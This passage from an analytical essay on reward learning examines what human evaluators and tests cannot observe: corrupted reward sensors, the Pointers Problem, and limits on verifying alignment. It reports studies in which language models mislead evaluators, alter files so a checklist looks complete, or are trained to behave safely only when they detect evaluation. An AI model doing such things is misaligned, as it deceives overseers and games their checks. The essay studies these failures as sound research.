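To do this, the learner must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in every course of events, and how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after every observation. Only the weights may be unknown, and the feedback may still not determine them. Suppose the evaluators assume that a grasped ball is always undamaged. Their approval reveals the combined weight of "grasped" and "undamaged", say 4, but not whether the weights are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. A robot needs the separate weights to decide how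 tightly to grip the ball. Feedback on one video in which the ball is clearly both grasped and damaged would determine them.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations cover every mix of features that can occur. The observations need not record the AI's actual behaviour, so a designer could add simulations to fill gaps in that coverage.

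Their description also covers evaluators who see everything but can't judge it. For example, someone may read every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Better access to the record would not help, but a more expert reader or a program that checks proofs might.

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list can be enough if it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true list allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but this proposal is preliminary and the paper is purely theoretical.

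### Evidence from people and language models

There is some evidence that real evaluators make the mistakes these theories describe. The people who watched the robot hand did so. Lang and Forré also cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers to questions and programming tasks. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file without an artificial evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator concluded that the model had completed a checklist.

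These measurements come from trained systems, so they are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the installation example, but they are not evidence of rewards that nobody could detect. The researchers could report that the hand had missed the ball or that the answers were wrong only because they had checked, and any experiment of this kind needs someone who can see what the evaluator missed.

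### When the reward signal itself is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a similar problem with faulty sensors and no human evaluator. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then displays the maximum reward. Formally, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that maps the true reward to the displayed one.

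Suppose the shower displays 1 and the kitchen displays 0.3. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.7, with a sensor that shows 1 minus the true value. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases, but it should stay in the shower in the first case and in the kitchen in the second.

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this. If the robot cannot rule out any reward function or corruption function, every hypothesis has a mirror image that produces the same displays. By the reasoning in the lamp example, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

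Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The paper constructs environments in which the agent can move freely and at most two states display a false reward. With ten risky states and rewards from 0.1 to 1, an agent that trusts the displays can lose 0.9 per round forever. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the true reward can lose just as much, for almost any prior. It settles on the state it considers best, but the displays are also consistent with that state being the worst and another being the best.

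The agent is stuck because it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. The paper's remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot's owner might tell it in the kitchen that standing in the shower is useless.

If the robot visits three states, and reports about the shower are reliable in at least two of them, a majority vote gives the shower's true reward. In general, if at most q states corrupt the reports, the agent can learn any state's true reward from reports made in more than 2q states. A single report from a state known to be reliable is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions and there are no traps, the agent can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret tends to zero.

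This result is about what is possible, and its proof uses a very slow method of exploration. With ten states and four actions, where getting from any state to any other takes at most five rounds on average, the proof's upper bound on the expected learning time is about 21 billion rounds.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, which is plausible for a faulty sensor. If the owner is wrong about showers, the reports will contain the same error wherever the robot hears them, so the majority will be wrong too. Likewise, asking a second person to read the installation log doesn't help, because the log is blank for everyone. But someone who reads the list of commands the assistant ran can see what it suppressed.

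### Caring about things that only exist in one's own model

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. A genocide is quietly taking place in one world, but he probably won't notice it in the pictures. If he doesn't, he will rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second.

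Wentworth claims that human values depend on latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person does not observe directly. An AI that learned only from his rankings would learn to value worlds that look good in pictures.

A person's choices may not reveal whether they want an outcome or evidence of it. As with Kosoy's effective reward, a mother who wants her child to be safe makes the same decisions as one who wants to receive messages that, in her view of the world, indicate a safe child. But an AI that pursued the second goal on her behalf could do so by forging messages from the school.

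The learner's model in the installation example includes the hidden failure, but an AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person cares about. Suppose someone wants two people to stay friends. An AI might predict every message they send and every visit they make without using anything that corresponds to friendship. More data about the pair would improve its predictions but would not show which part of its model the wish refers to. Kosoy faced the same difficulty when she considered how to extend a reward from one model of the world to another.

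A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that the topic covers several related problems and that people disagree about which is the main one. The important distinction here is between lacking evidence and lacking a translation. Telling Wentworth about the genocide would correct his ranking, but an AI can't learn what counts as friendship from photographs or reports unless it can connect the word to something in its own model.

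*The Pointers Problem Distilled* goes further and claims that some information human values depend on is impossible to acquire. Its examples are another person's inner experience of happiness and the condition of beings we do not know exist. These examples resemble Alice's monster much more than an installation error does.

### Testing what an AI has learned

After training, an evaluator may also try to find out which goal a system has. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, asks whether the system's behaviour in tests can reveal this. Two hypotheses about the system are normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same behaviour in the tests. One hypothesis might be that the system always follows safety rules, and the other that it follows them only when it appears to be under test.

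Santos-Grueiro's main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the system's behaviour may depend on cues that distinguish tests from real use, and that at least two hypotheses agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the evaluator cannot use the tests to tell those hypotheses apart.

This follows almost immediately from the third assumption. The proof does not need the cues, because no finite set of tests determines what a sufficiently flexible system does in untested situations. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not as proof that testing is useless. How much it matters for a real system depends on whether a hypothesis of the second kind is plausible for that system.

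A more informative result limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. The probability of any set of actions differs between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's input reveals about which setting it is in. With equal numbers of tests and real uses, I is about 0.69 if the input always reveals the setting. If I is only 0.005, the probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps. However, the limit applies to average behaviour, so a system could still fail every time in some rare situation.

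Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation of agents crossing a grid with deadly lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. An agent designed to take risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails failed in 0.008 percent of tests and 48 percent of real uses. A robust agent failed in 0.009 percent of tests and 0.024 percent of real uses. The simulation confirms that the agents behave as designed, but it doesn't show how often training produces such agents.

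In an experiment for the same paper, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new requests, it always gave the right label if the announcement used the wording from training. But it had mostly learned to react to that wording. With paraphrased announcements, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and only one of those labels was "comply".

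Santos-Grueiro reports that about 1,500 examples and ordinary training methods were enough to produce a model that switches its behaviour between situations. This shows that such a model can exist and is easy to make, in response to people who expect training to favour simpler systems that behave the same way everywhere. But the examples explicitly taught the model to switch, so the experiment does not show that training would lead to this behaviour when nobody intends it.

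A tester who used the deployment announcement would see the switch on the first request. Santos-Grueiro also suggests examining a model's internal activity, which may differ between two systems that behave identically, but does not claim that current techniques can reliably detect such differences.

### Undetectable in principle or unseen in practice

These cases differ in what it would take to find out the truth:

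| What is hidden | Who cannot see it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A suppressed installation error | A person who reads only the log | The list of commands |
| A mistake in a proof | A reader without the expertise | An expert or a proof-checking program |
| The true reward in the shower | A robot that relies on its own sensor there | Reliable reports received elsewhere |
| A switch triggered by "deployment" | A tester who only announces evaluations | A test with the other announcement |
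| Another being's inner experience | Possibly everyone else | Disputed |
| The monster's happiness | Everyone | Nothing |

The first four rows can still be relevant to the dispute about the last. A reward is unobservable only relative to a particular learner, such as a training process that uses only comparisons of logs. For that process, the two reward functions for a successful installation are observationally equivalent, however many comparisons it receives. The existence of a better-informed person does not reduce the process's regret if it never consults that person.

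There may also be little practical difference between evaluators who cannot check something and evaluators who rarely do. If developers collect 10,000 comparisons, and evaluators check the full list of commands in one out of every 100,000 on average, the chance that any of the comparisons includes a check is about 10 percent. Theorem 5.2 shows which additional views would remove the ambiguity, just as the theory of partial monitoring shows which signals would make a hopeless game learnable.

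Kosoy's definition of an instrumental reward allows both candidate reward functions in the installation problem, because they depend only on differences that the assistant can detect. The assistant sees the full state, so it knows whether it suppressed an error. It is uncertain about what people value, and Kosoy already proposed that an AI should learn this by communicating with its user. An evaluator who sees both kinds of success, including the commands, can say whether she values them equally. These examples therefore don't show that Kosoy's restriction on rewards excludes anything a designer needs, though they do show that a designer needs more than her Theorem 2, which doesn't cover uncertainty purely about values.

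The remedies also support her view. In each of the first four rows, the practical advice is to obtain better evidence, even if it is expensive, so the reward is imperceptible in her terms, not unobservable. Alice, by contrast, has no way to obtain better evidence about the monster.

The evidence from AI training is a good reason to study which rewards a given source of feedback leaves undetermined, but a weak reason to study goals that no possible evidence could bear on, because somebody could check the answer in all the experiments.

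Inner experience is the hardest case for Kosoy. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about whether some creature suffers but predict the same behaviour and the same brain activity. Her original definition would require the same reward for both, although many people would care greatly which is true. If no such pair of hypotheses is possible, suffering can be investigated like any other fact. If one is possible, people already have goals of the kind she doubted were interesting. An AI that learned from them could adopt their concern and their best guess about the creature, but could never find out whether the guess was right.
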